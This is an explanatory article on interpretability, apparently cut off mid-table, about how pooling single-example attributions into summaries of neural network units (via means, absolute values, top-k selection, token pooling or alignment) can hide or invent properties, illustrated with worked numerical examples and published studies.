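# How pooling explanations of single examples into a summary of a neural network unit can mislead

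## How is a summary of a unit built from explanations of single examples?

A unit-level summary is a single picture, number, ranking or description of what one component of a neural network does, computed from the component's behaviour on many inputs. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained networks turn inputs into outputs, use these summaries because nobody specifies what each component does. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network performs well, so a researcher who wants to know what a component has learned to detect has to run the network on examples and observe how the component responds.

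### Units and explanations of single examples

A network passes its input through a series of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. A unit is any single component whose behaviour someone summarises. It may be a neuron, which is one number in such a list. In an image network it may be a channel, which is a detector applied at every position of the picture. In a language model it may be an attention head, which carries information from one token (a word or piece of a word) to another. A unit's activation is the number it outputs on a given input, or at one position in that input, and the unit "fires" when its activation is clearly above zero.

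A unit's activation shows that it fired, but not what made it fire. To explain why it fired, researchers compute an attribution, a score for how much one part of an input, or one component of the model, contributed to an output on one example. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) classes such explanations as local because each applies to one input, and notes that many methods designed for a network's final output are easy to adapt to a hidden neuron.

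Two families of method dominate, and Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, put their formulas side by side. Write x₁, ..., x_N for the parts of the input, such as pixels, and u(x) for the unit's activation. Gradient times input gives part i the score

x_i · ∂u/∂x_i

which is the value of the part multiplied by the rate at which the activation changes when that part changes slightly. Occlusion deletes the part and measures what happens:

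u(x) − u(x with x_i set to 0)

Both scores can be positive, for a part that raises the activation, or negative, for a part that lowers it. The gradient takes little compute because one forward and one backward pass through the network score every part. Occlusion needs a new pass for each part, and Ancona and colleagues mention perturbation methods that take hours on a single image. The result of occlusion also depends on how much the researcher covers at a time. In their example, the scores focused on the main subject of the photograph only with the larger grey patches.

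If u is a weighted sum, gradient times input and occlusion both give the weight times the input. Otherwise they can disagree. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input assigns x no credit, while occlusion assigns it 1. The paper's own method, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the path from a neutral baseline input to the actual one and multiplies that average by the change in input, which here also gives 1.

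Ablation applies the idea of occlusion to the model's own parts. A researcher removes a unit's output, for instance by setting it to zero, and measures the effect on the model. This shows how much the unit matters, but as *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out, it cannot show whether the unit encodes the concept assigned to it.

### Units with more than one meaning

Many units are hard to describe in one line. The best-known example is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Feature Visualization* (2017) presented synthetic images that had been optimised both to make this unit fire and to differ from one another. They showed cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described the unit as responding to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. They considered whether these shared a hidden theme and concluded that they did not,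 because whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts appear as separate things in the synthetic images. A unit like this, which responds to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input, is called polysemantic. Language models also have polysemantic units. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

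A leading explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that a network can represent more features (properties of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. These directions are only nearly at right angles, so the network has to tolerate some interference between features. This works when few features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue as three evenly spaced arrows in a plane. Colours stay distinct as long as no colour mixes more than two of the three.

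A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. If h is the list of activations in a layer, then in the formulation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the SAE computes

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), and then ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

where the W's and b's are learned weights and offsets. Training pulls the reconstruction ĥ towards h, and the function σ, together with a penalty, keeps nearly all entries of f at zero. The list f is much longer than h. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons and concentrated on a version with 4,096 entries. Each entry is an SAE feature, and each is a new unit that arrives without a name, so the work of describing units starts again with a longer list.

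Summaries are needed because these lists are long. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* says that manually inspecting neurons "doesn't scale well", and the company used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of five language models, and the widest SAEs have about a million features. The number of examples is also large. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran their models over 10 million tokens of text. For one SAE with 131,000 features, that gives about 1.3 trillion activation values. Fewer than 60 features are active on a token, but that still leaves up to 600 million nonzero activations to read for a single layer.

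### The pipeline

Call the explanation of a unit on example i aᵢ. It may be a number, a map of attributions over an image, a list of contributions from the layer below, or a piece of text with the firing tokens marked. The summary is then

S = T(a₁, ..., aₙ)

where T is the pooling rule. Three decisions settle which a's go in: the probe dataset (the collection of inputs on which researchers observe the unit), the score that ranks the examples, and the number kept. Alignment, normalisation and the aggregation statistic make up T. A person or a model may then put S into words.

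Two recent pipelines summarize units for different purposes. Paulo and colleagues wanted a sentence describing each SAE feature. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, wanted to split polysemantic units in image networks into cleaner parts, so they needed to know which neurons in the layer below drive a unit on each kind of image.

| Choice | Paulo and colleagues | Bağcı and colleagues |
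|---|---|---|
| Probe dataset | 10 million tokens of text | Unlabelled images of the user's choosing |
| Ranking score | Activation of the feature | Activation of the unit at one image location or token |
| Number kept | 40 excerpts of 32 tokens; top, random and decile sampling compared | The k strongest locations or tokens |
| Alignment | None: the firing token can stand anywhere | None needed |
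| Normalisation | Whole excerpt, with activation strengths listed after it | Each contribution list rescaled to length 1 |
| Pooling | A language model reads the excerpts together | Clustering, then a weighted average in each cluster |
| Label | A sentence from Llama 3.1 70B | None: the result is one list per cluster |

The probe dataset limits every later step. Bağcı and colleagues state that it defines which concepts their method can extract, and Paulo and colleagues measured a similar effect. On their usual text sample, 15% of the features in the 131,000-feature SAE never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. When they ran the same features on a text collection closer to the model's training data, those shares fell to 1% and 15%. Researchers who study image units also vary the dataset deliberately. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) reports results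 on three datasets, and the simplest, Cityscapes, consists of street scenes. Someone who examined the cat and car unit only on street scenes could reasonably call it a car detector.

Ranking examples by activation is the usual choice, but not the only one. A channel has an activation at every position of an image, so researchers must also decide whether to rank images by their highest or average activation, or to treat each position as a separate example. Activation can also be the wrong quantity to rank by. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model write words related to reputation, while the inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern. To see what such a feature does, it makes more sense to rank examples by its effect on the output. *ADAG* (2026), a system for describing the components involved in a language model's computation, allows for this with a prompt that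 lists candidate next tokens, each with a score from −10 to 10 for how strongly a neuron promotes or suppresses it.

Most pipelines then apply top-k selection, which keeps only a small number k of examples, those on which the unit scores highest. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a baseline method that stores a feature's 1,000 strongest activations and draws 15 of them at random. It also mentions earlier work in which using more than five to ten top examples brought little improvement. The main alternative is to keep every example that scores above a threshold. If the threshold is a percentile, the number kept grows with the dataset. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) adds inputs that resemble the strongest examples but barely activate the unit.

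Alignment means shifting the explanations before pooling so that a chosen reference point, such as the place where the unit fired most, is in the same position in each. Images need this because the same object can appear in different places. Zhou and colleagues used alignment to estimate a unit's receptive field, the part of the image that drives it. Lists of contributions from the layer below need no shifting, because each entry refers to the same neuron in every example.

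Normalisation puts the explanations on a common scale but discards their original magnitudes. Bağcı and colleagues rescale each contribution list because they care which neurons took part, not how strongly, so (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8). Written-explanation pipelines often map activations to a range such as 0 to 10, so a unit that peaks at 0.5 can look identical to one that peaks at 50.

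The aggregation statistic is the rule that turns many per-example values into one, such as a mean, a mean absolute value, a median, a maximum or a quantile. In a signed average, positive and negative attributions can offset each other, which is called cancellation. If the values are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large values make up a substantial share of the total, the mean may depend mostly on a few examples. Bağcı and colleagues group similar contribution lists and then average within each group, giving more weight to lists that clearly belong, so a unit with three meanings can end up with three summaries.

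When a language model reads forty excerpts and writes a sentence, it pools and labels in one step without such a formula, and the wording of its instructions becomes part of T. *ADAG* prompts for explanations "as concise as possible, using as few words as possible". This is sensible if the unit has one meaning, but with the cat and car unit it would encourage the model to leave something out.

### Survival and artifact

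A property of a summary survives pooling if it is true of the individual examples, or of a stated share of them. If a summary reads "sport" and 34 of the 40 excerpts behind it concern sport, the property survives at 85%. That figure describes only the excerpts that someone kept. Describing the unit as a whole requires two more measures. Recall is the share of the unit's firings that the explanation covers, and precision is the share of inputs matching the explanation that make the unit fire. "Sport" could fit every kept excerpt and still have a precision of 2% if the unit actually responds to one particular team.

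A property of a summary is an artifact if the same procedure would produce it from inputs or units that lack it. The property then comes from the pooling or the probe dataset. For example, a summary of an image unit might show a bright blob in the middle of the frame. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, so a unit with no preference for the middle could produce the same blob. Putting such a unit through the same steps would show whether it does.

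A property can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. If the probe dataset contains only English, "fires on English text" fits every excerpt and stays in the summary. But it is an artifact of the dataset, because any unit would get the same description, including one that fires just as readily on Korean.

Comparisons of this kind have cast doubt on interpretability results before. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in a layer, which mix its neurons in arbitrary proportions, often seem interpretable too, though less often than single neurons do. A coherent set of top images is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall that in poorly designed experiments on language models, many methods for reading linguistic information out of a network appeared to extract more from random representations than from trained ones.

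A claim that survives pooling can also be false of the function if the a's are misleading. For the function that flattens out above 1, gradient times input is zero at every input larger than 1, so its mean over a thousand such inputs is also zero. "The input contributes nothing" is true of all thousand explanations but false of the function, and occlusion gives 1 on each of the same inputs. The error is in the attributions rather than in T, so a different average would not help.

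## What do the mean and other statistics keep of the individual attributions?

Very different lists of attributions can have the same mean. The mean is 2 for a part of the input that contributes 2 on every example, and also for a part that contributes 200 on one example in a hundred and nothing on the others. The median distinguishes the two parts, since it is 2 for the first and 0 for the second, but it is also 0 for a part that never contributes.

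### Seven statistics on five inputs

Suppose a unit depends on three parts of its input, A, B and C, and a researcher computes each part's attribution on the same five inputs.

| Part | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 6 | −6 | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Researchers usually pool such scores by taking the signed mean or the mean absolute value. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) proposed adding the range, the 5th to 95th percentile range, and the number of times a part ranks among the top few.

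| Statistic | Calculation | Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | Add the scores, divide by their number | How much does the part add on balance? | 2 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Mean absolute value | Drop the minus signs, then average | How large is its effect on average, in either direction? | 2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Median | Sort the scores, take the middle one | What does it contribute on a middling input? | 2 | 0 | 0 |
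| Maximum | Take the largest score | How far can it raise the activation? | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Range | Largest score minus smallest | How far apart are its most extreme effects? | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 5th to 95th percentile range | 95th percentile minus 5th | How far apart are its effects without the extremes? | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Frequency in the top one | Share of inputs on which its absolute score is the largest | How often does it matter most? | 0% | 80% | 20% |

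The percentile row assumes that the same proportions hold over a large dataset, since five scores are too few for percentiles.

C ranks first by signed mean, B by mean absolute value, and A by median. All three rankings are calculated correctly from the same fifteen scores, so "the most important part" is meaningful only if the writer names the statistic.

Only the signed mean adds up across parts. On the five inputs, the three scores total 8, −4, 8, −4 and 14, which averages 4.4, and the three signed means also total 4.4. With a method like integrated gradients, the scores for one input sum to the difference between the unit's output on that input and on the baseline, so the signed means divide the average difference exactly among the parts. The mean absolute values total 9.2, which doesn't correspond to anything in the unit's output. The medians total 2, but the median of the five totals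 is 8.

The median doesn't reflect anything that happens on fewer than half of the inputs. That makes it a poor choice for SAE features, nearly all of which have a median activation of zero because they fire on so few tokens.

The maximum and the range depend on the size of the probe dataset, because new inputs can raise them but never lower them. A researcher who compares the maximum of one unit over a thousand inputs with the maximum of another over a million is partly comparing the sizes of the datasets. The percentile range does not have this problem, but it can miss rare effects. If C scored 12 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, its range would still be 12 and its percentile range would be 0.

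Counting how often a part ranks among the top few requires a cutoff, and the result can depend on which cutoff the researcher chooses. A never has the largest absolute score, so it comes last in the table. If the researcher counts the top two scores instead, A comes first, at 100% of the five inputs, followed by B at 80% and C at 20%.

### Cancellation

B has a signed mean of 0, although it moves the unit's activation by 6 on four of the five inputs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) had to deal with this problem in *AtP* when they searched for the components of a language model that matter for a given behaviour. The reference method for such a search is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on a prompt that produces the behaviour, replaces one component's activation with its value on a reference prompt, and records the effect I, the resulting change in the model's loss or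 another measure of the behaviour.

Patching requires a new pass for every component, and Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The researchers therefore estimate the effect from a gradient. If n is the component's activation and L the loss,

Î = (n on the reference prompt − n on the original prompt) · ∂L/∂n

This is gradient times input, with a change in activation in place of the input. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component on one pair of prompts.

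To describe a component's role in general, they average its effects over many pairs. They define its contribution as |mean(I)|, the size of its net effect, but estimate it with mean(|Î|), which takes the absolute value on each pair before averaging. If they averaged first, effects of opposite sign could cancel. Because the individual estimates are imprecise, the result might then be much too small, and the search could miss a component that matters.

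Their cancellation ratio measures how much of the total effect disappears in a signed average:

1 − |ΣI| / Σ|I|

The sums run over all prompt pairs. The ratio equals one minus the absolute value of the signed mean divided by the mean absolute value. For A it is 1 − 10/10 = 0, for B it is 1 − 0/24 = 1, and for C it is 1 − 12/12 = 0. A and C get the same ratio, even though A contributes on every input and C on only one, because the ratio detects only opposite signs.

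The ratio also depends on the number of examples. If a component's effects are equal in size and random in sign, chance alone leaves some imbalance, and the ratio averages about 0.63 over five examples and 0.93 over 120. So a ratio of 0.63 from five examples is no evidence that the component has a preferred direction.

Kramár and colleagues plotted the ratio for models of various sizes on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They used 120 prompt pairs built from six first names. They grouped components by total absolute effect and concluded that cancellation happens frequently. They did not measure how many important components a search using signed averages would miss. Their result supports taking precautions against cancellation, but it doesn't show how many published summaries cancellation has distorted.

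Effects can also cancel within a single attribution, and no choice of average can undo this, even one that uses absolute values. A component may affect the output directly and also, in the opposite direction, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the correct value.

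To deal with this, the researchers block the gradient through one later layer at a time, compute an estimate for each blocked layer, and average the absolute values. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect exposes the direct one. Among the most serious misses that this procedure corrected, two components had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. The median ratio was 0.77 among components with any direct effect. A third component had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused that miss, it must have been between indirect routes.

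### What absolute values lose

Taking absolute values keeps B's positive and negative attributions from cancelling, but it discards their sign. A part that always raises the activation by 4.8 and a part that always lowers it by 4.8 have the same mean absolute value as B, which does neither consistently. Kramár and colleagues accept this because they want to measure importance, and they note that the sign may be of interest in other work. The sign usually matters to someone who wants to know what a unit detects, because "fires on dogs" and "goes silent on dogs" are different descriptions.

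A part's attributions can have opposite signs even when the unit treats the part consistently. Suppose a unit computes u = 5x, and x is 1, −1, 2 and −2 on four inputs. Gradient times input gives 5, −5, 10 and −10, so the signed mean is 0, the cancellation ratio is 1, and the mean absolute value is 7.5. But the unit multiplies x by 5 every time, and the attributions vary only because x does. Averaging the gradients alone gives 5, which describes this unit correctly.

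Taking absolute values also prevents noise from averaging out. If a part's scores are normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their signed mean shrinks towards 0 as the researcher adds examples, but their mean absolute value settles at about 0.8σ. In a long list of parts, some that do nothing will therefore appear to have a moderate effect, however many examples the researcher adds.

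How quickly a signed average settles is the subject of Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. They had in mind averages over altered versions of one image, such as copies with different colours, but the inequality they use holds for any independent examples from the same source. If all scores lie between z_l and z_u, the average falls within t of its long-run value, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of examples reaches

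m = (z_u − z_l)² · ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For scores that span 1, this gives 185 examples for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. Scores that span 10 require about 18,400 examples for the same error. With 40 examples drawn at random, the error is at most about a fifth of the span, at the same confidence.

The span depends on the attribution method. Binder and colleagues analyse layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and passes credit back through the network. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it. In the version that passes on only positive contributions, every score stays between 0 and 1 however large the network's weights are, while the corresponding limit for a gradient grows with the weights. But the formula covers only precision, so a million more inputs like B's would just make it more certain that B's signed mean is 0.

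Mean absolute values are also rarely zero, so pictures made from them tend to be crowded. Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, had this problem when they explained image embeddings, the lists of hundreds of numbers by which a network represents an image. Each number has its own attribution map, and nobody can inspect hundreds of maps per image. A mean absolute value over the maps can distinguish the scores −1, 1, 0, 0 from four zeros, which a signed mean cannot, but it is zero only where every map is zero.

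They suggest the variance instead. It is 2/3 for −1, 1, 0, 0 and 1/4 for 1, 1, 1, 0, whose mean is 3/4. On their images, the variance produced sparser maps than the mean absolute value did. But a summary that uses the variance over inputs would miss any part that contributes the same amount on every input, such as A in the five-input example, whose variance is 0. Bertolini and colleagues use different statistics for different purposes. To find the dominant features of an image, they combine absolute values over a layer's channels with the variance over the embedding. To find what the embedding leaves out, they use absolute values for both. They consider signed means useful where the direction of a contribution matters.

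A summary can also keep the direction of each attribution and discard its size. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) checks whether a concept such as stripes pushes a classifier towards a class such as zebra. Its score is the share of inputs on which the concept's effect is positive. In the five-input example, this share is 100% for A, 40% for B and 20% for C. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) object in *Visual-TCAV* that "grass" and "dimples" could have identical scores for the class "golf ball" even if one contributes far more.

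Their alternative sets negative attributions to zero, because they want the evidence in favour of the class, and then averages the sizes of the contributions over, say, 200 images of the class. Setting negatives to zero would turn B's scores into 6, 0, 6, 0, 0, with a mean of 2.4, the same as C's.

### Comparing several rankings

Okeson and colleagues tested whether people who build models would benefit from seeing more than one statistic. Their models predict outcomes from tables of data. They used SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for each prediction among the table's columns, such as age. The SHAP software also ranks the columns for the whole model by the mean absolute value of their attributions over the training data.

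One model uses US census records (the Adult dataset) to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The other uses the NHANES health survey to predict a person's risk of dying. Age ranks first in both by mean absolute attribution, but the ranks of other columns change a lot with the statistic. In the Adult model, capital loss ranks eighth by mean absolute attribution but second by range, because a few people have extremely high losses. These could be data errors or real cases, and a developer who sees only the usual ranking has little reason to check.

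Capital gain has the third-highest mean absolute value, but it is among the top three columns for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week is among the top three for 34%, although its mean absolute value is much lower, at 0.43 against 0.73. So capital gain, like part C, has large effects on a minority of inputs.

In the health model, the attributions for red and white blood cell counts both have a large range, but only the white cell count still ranks highly once the most extreme 5% at each end are removed. The white cell count affects a sizeable group of people, while the effect of the red cell count may come from a few outliers.

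In the summer of 2020 the researchers interviewed ten developers with experience of such tools, including data scientists and PhD students. All ten used the ranking by mean absolute value somewhere in their work. Some already knew its weakness and mentioned rare columns that have a large influence when present.

Seven of the ten came back for a second interview of about an hour. Each received a notebook with a model, the standard ranking, and plots of every column's full distribution of scores. They explained what the model had learned and how they would debug it. Then they reconsidered their answers using a second notebook, which added rankings by range, by percentile range, and by how often each column was in the top three.

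Five of the seven participants looked for columns on which the rankings disagreed. One of them found that outliers had lifted capital gain into the top three. Another followed up a high rank for diastolic blood pressure and found patients with values below 20, which are hardly realistic and probably stand for missing or mistyped entries. Three participants also looked for columns that ranked highly everywhere, and became more confident about those columns. Overall, though, the participants became less certain that they understood the model. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this, because the earlier confidence rested on too simple a picture. The most common complaint was about time, and the participants disagreed about which ranking suits which task.

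The first notebook already contained the full distributions, so the participants could have found the outliers without the new rankings, but they mostly concentrated on the top three to five columns in the list. Publishing the individual scores next to a summary may therefore help less than adding a second summary that contradicts the first.

The interviews covered only seven people, all experienced, and everyone saw the standard ranking first, so a second look at the same model might have raised some doubts even without the extra rankings. The figures for capital loss and capital gain do not depend on the interviews, and they show that changing the statistic can reorder a real model's explanation.

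### Averaged curves

A summary can also be a curve, for example of how strongly a unit fires as the contrast of an edge increases. The mean curve may then have a shape that no individual curve has. Psychologists debated this problem for learning curves in the 1950s, and in 1956 William Estes classified curves by whether averaging preserves their form.

*On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models* (Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch, 2024) gives examples of when averaging across people preserves the form of a curve and when it doesn't. The average of straight lines is also a straight line. If the time a person needs to search their memory is a + b·M, where M is the number of items they are holding in mind, then the intercept and slope of the group average are the averages of the individual ones. The average of exponential curves is generally not exponential. Suppose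 that two people forget exponentially, one at a rate of 1 per day and the other at 0.1. Their average falls at a rate of 0.55 at the start and of almost exactly 0.1 after ten days, while neither person's rate ever changes. Power laws, such as y = a·xᵇ, become straight lines when both variables are on a logarithmic scale, so averaging the logarithms preserves their form, whereas averaging the raw values generally does not.

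Real data show the same distortion. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* describes an analysis by Heathcote and colleagues of 40 datasets on learning, with 475 people. An exponential curve fitted better than a power law in more than 80% of individual cases, but averaging biased the results towards a power law. In the paper's own measurements of forgetting, the power law also fitted individuals worse, with an error on average 31% larger than the exponential's. The difference was negligible when the researchers fitted one curve to all 921 data points.

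Averaging is especially likely to hide sudden changes. If each learner discovers a rule suddenly, but at a different time, the group's average performance rises gradually. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* describes this problem in research on how people and animals learn categories, and cites Estes's warning that an infinite variety of individual curves can produce the same mean curve. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning in animals, argues that group averages have obscured how quickly many animals go from novice to expert.

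Averaging a unit's responses can produce the same illusion. Suppose a unit switches from 0 to 1 at a certain contrast, and this threshold is 0.1 on one image, 0.2 on the next, and so on up to 1.0 on the tenth. As contrast increases, the average over the ten images climbs steadily from 0 to 1. It would be wrong to conclude that the unit responds in proportion to contrast, because it does not respond that way on any of the images.

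Averaging does little harm when the individual curves are similar. Erdfelder and colleagues report that in simulations of psychological models, pooled results are typically quite accurate if people differ only a little and the model is simple. Pooling can even be better when there are few observations per person, because the individual estimates are then unreliable. The equivalent case for a unit is when the attribution method is noisy and the unit processes the examples in similar ways.

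Products need extra care. The mean of a product equals the product of the means only if the two quantities are uncorrelated:

mean(x · g) = mean(x) · mean(g) + cov(x, g)

Let x be the value of an input part and g the gradient. Suppose x is 2 and g is 0 on one example, and x is 0 and g is 2 on another. Gradient times input is 0 on both examples, so the average attribution is 0, but multiplying the average gradient by the average input gives 1. A researcher who stores only those two averages cannot recover the average attribution.

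### Selective cells with a flat average

Neuroscientists have long known of a case where averaging removes everything of interest. To find out what a visual neuron responds to, they show an animal a long series of random images and average the ones that came just before each spike (the electrical pulse by which a neuron signals). This average is called the spike-triggered average. If the neuron fires when certain parts of the image are light and others dark, the average shows that pattern.

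Complex cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex, respond equally to an image and to its negative, in which light and dark are swapped. The image and its negative cancel in the spike-triggered average, so the average is flat. A neuron whose firing did not depend on the images would also have a flat average.

Taking absolute values does not solve this, as shown by an example with two pixels, where 1 is light and −1 is dark. One unit responds to an edge in either direction, so it fires on (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Another responds to uniform brightness or darkness, so it fires on (1, 1) and (−1, −1). For both units, the signed mean is (0, 0) and the mean absolute value is (1, 1). The units differ in the product of the two pixels, which is always −1 for the edge unit and always 1 for the other. Any statistic computed separately for each pixel cannot capture this difference.

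Covariance is the average of such products after subtracting the means. *Construction of Direction Selectivity through Local Energy Computations in Primary Visual Cortex* used the spike-triggered covariance because most neurons in primary visual cortex seem to respond to more than one stimulus feature, which a single average cannot represent. The researchers subtracted the covariance of all stimuli from the covariance of the stimuli that preceded spikes. They then extracted the eigenvectors of the difference, which are the patterns along which the two sets of stimuli differ most in their spread.

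A simple model cell shows why this works. Let the stimulus s be a list of independent pixel values from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let k be the cell's preferred pattern, scaled to length 1, and let the cell fire in proportion to (k·s)². The stimuli s and −s cause the same response, so the average stimulus, weighted by the spikes each stimulus causes, is zero. The same weighting raises the variance along k from 1 to 3 but leaves it at 1 along every direction at right angles to k, so the change in variance shows which pattern the cell prefers.

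*Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* applied the method to recordings from cats. In 17 of 26 complex cells, it found two patterns of light and dark stripes with similar orientation and spacing, offset by about a quarter of a cycle. The other nine cells had one such pattern. The covariance therefore revealed clear preferences in a type of cell whose average is blank.

*Spike-triggered covariance* (Samengo and Gollisch, 2012) points out that the original covariance method is guaranteed to work only for stimuli from a Gaussian distribution, and extends it to some others. Photographs and text are not Gaussian. The method also assumes that a cell applies a small set of linear filters and combines their outputs nonlinearly to set its firing rate, as *Spike-triggered neural characterization* (Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues) describes. The number of covariances makes the method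 hard to use on an artificial network, since a patch of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 means but about 50 million distinct covariances. Clustering the examples before averaging can separate a light-dark edge from a dark-light one with less computation.

### Pooling over positions within one example

A unit in a language model has an activation at every token, so researchers often pool over the tokens of each text before they pool over texts. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* and similar work must pool over tokens because a classifier takes one list of numbers per text, however long the text is.

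*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares three ways to reduce a text's activations to one value per unit. Last-token pooling keeps only the activations at the final token, which in most language models is the only position with access to the whole text. Mean pooling averages each unit's activations over all tokens, and max pooling takes each unit's highest activation. If a unit outputs 10 on one of 100 tokens and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.1, the same as for a unit that outputs 0.1 on every token. Its maximum is 10, but a single outlier would also produce that maximum.

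The study used these lists to detect environmental, social and governance topics in text. Last-token pooling did best on the environmental task and max pooling on the other two, which seemed harder. Max pooling may have done better there because it preserves the few strong signals in these texts.

Other comparisons also show no general winner. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses SAE features to choose training examples for a language model. Models trained on examples chosen with last-token pooling scored 2.24% on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, compared with 1.96% for mean pooling. On a second set of benchmarks, the scores were 31.50% and 31.46%. These differences are small and come from one configuration, so they are weak evidence for preferring either rule.

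Max pooling can also combine activations that never occurred together. If one token has activations (5, 0) on two units and another has (0, 5), the maximum is (5, 5), although no token activated both units. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) provides evidence that this matters when detecting false statements by language models. The researchers trained a small network to process the activations either before or after pooling. When they pooled the raw activations first, max pooling did worse than mean pooling in nine of twelve settings. When the network processed each token first, max pooling did better in all twelve. With Llama 3.3 70B on trivia questions, this change of order raised the accuracy measure for max pooling from 0.880 to 0.937, while mean pooling stayed almost the same, at 0.913 and 0.911. Processing each token first lets the network use combinations of activations before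 max pooling mixes values from different tokens.

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) keeps the N strongest SAE features at each token, sets the others to zero, and sums the results over the text. This can remove a feature from the summary even if it is active on every token. Suppose N is 1 and a text has four tokens. One feature scores 3 on every token, another scores 4 on only the first and third, and a third scores 4 on only the second and fourth. The first feature has the largest total, 12, but it is never the strongest at any token, so it ends up with 0 while the other two get 8 each. Because the method sums instead of averaging, a text twice as long tends to get values twice as large.

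The most direct measurement of what a mean over positions discards comes from robotics. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. The researchers trained two kinds of SAE on one of these models, π0.5. One kind encoded each token separately. The other encoded the average over all tokens and copied the result back to every position. They then replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the model control a simulated robot.

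Without any replacement, the robot succeeded in 93.8% of attempts. With the token-by-token SAEs in the part of the model that generates movements, it succeeded in 83.6% on average across 18 layers. With the averaged SAEs, success fell to 8.9%. On a different set of ten tasks, the robot completed 1,748 of 2,500 attempts with the token-by-token SAEs and 9 of 2,500 with the averaged SAEs. The two kinds of SAE had the same number of features and the same training settings, so the averaging probably caused the difference.

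Averaging had a different effect in the part of the model that processes the images and the instruction. It reduced success to zero in layers 0 to 12, but in layers 14 to 17 the robot still succeeded in 60% to 85% of attempts. According to the study, this is because activations in these late layers hardly vary between positions, so their mean is close to the value at each position.

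## What does lining examples up before averaging add to the picture?

Averaging attribution maps pixel by pixel works well only if the thing a unit detects is at the same pixels in every image. Suppose a unit fires on lamps, and the lamp covers a different tenth of each image. The average map then has a tenth of the lamp's attribution everywhere, much like the map of a unit that responds to overall brightness. If the researcher first shifts each map to center the lamp, the lamp reappears in the average. But the researcher has to choose how far to shift each map, and that choice can itself create a pattern in the average.

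### Re-centred receptive fields

The theoretical size of a unit's receptive field, the area that can affect its activation at all, follows from the architecture, because each layer looks at small windows of the layer below and the windows add up. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, wanted to know how much of this area units actually use. They compared two image networks with the same architecture, one trained to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and the other to recognise objects. Their procedure for each unit has five steps:

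1. Run 200,000 images through the network and keep the K images with the highest activation.
2. Cover a patch of 11 by 11 pixels with random content, and move the patch over the image in steps of 3 pixels. This gives about 5,000 altered copies of each image.
3. Run every copy through the network and record how much the activation changes. The changes form a "discrepancy map", with large values where the patch hid something important.
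4. Shift each map so that the location where the unit fired most on the original image is in the middle.
5. Average the K shifted maps.

Zhou and colleagues treated the resulting fields as squares and reported the length of a side in pixels:

| Layer | Theoretical size | Scene network | Object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
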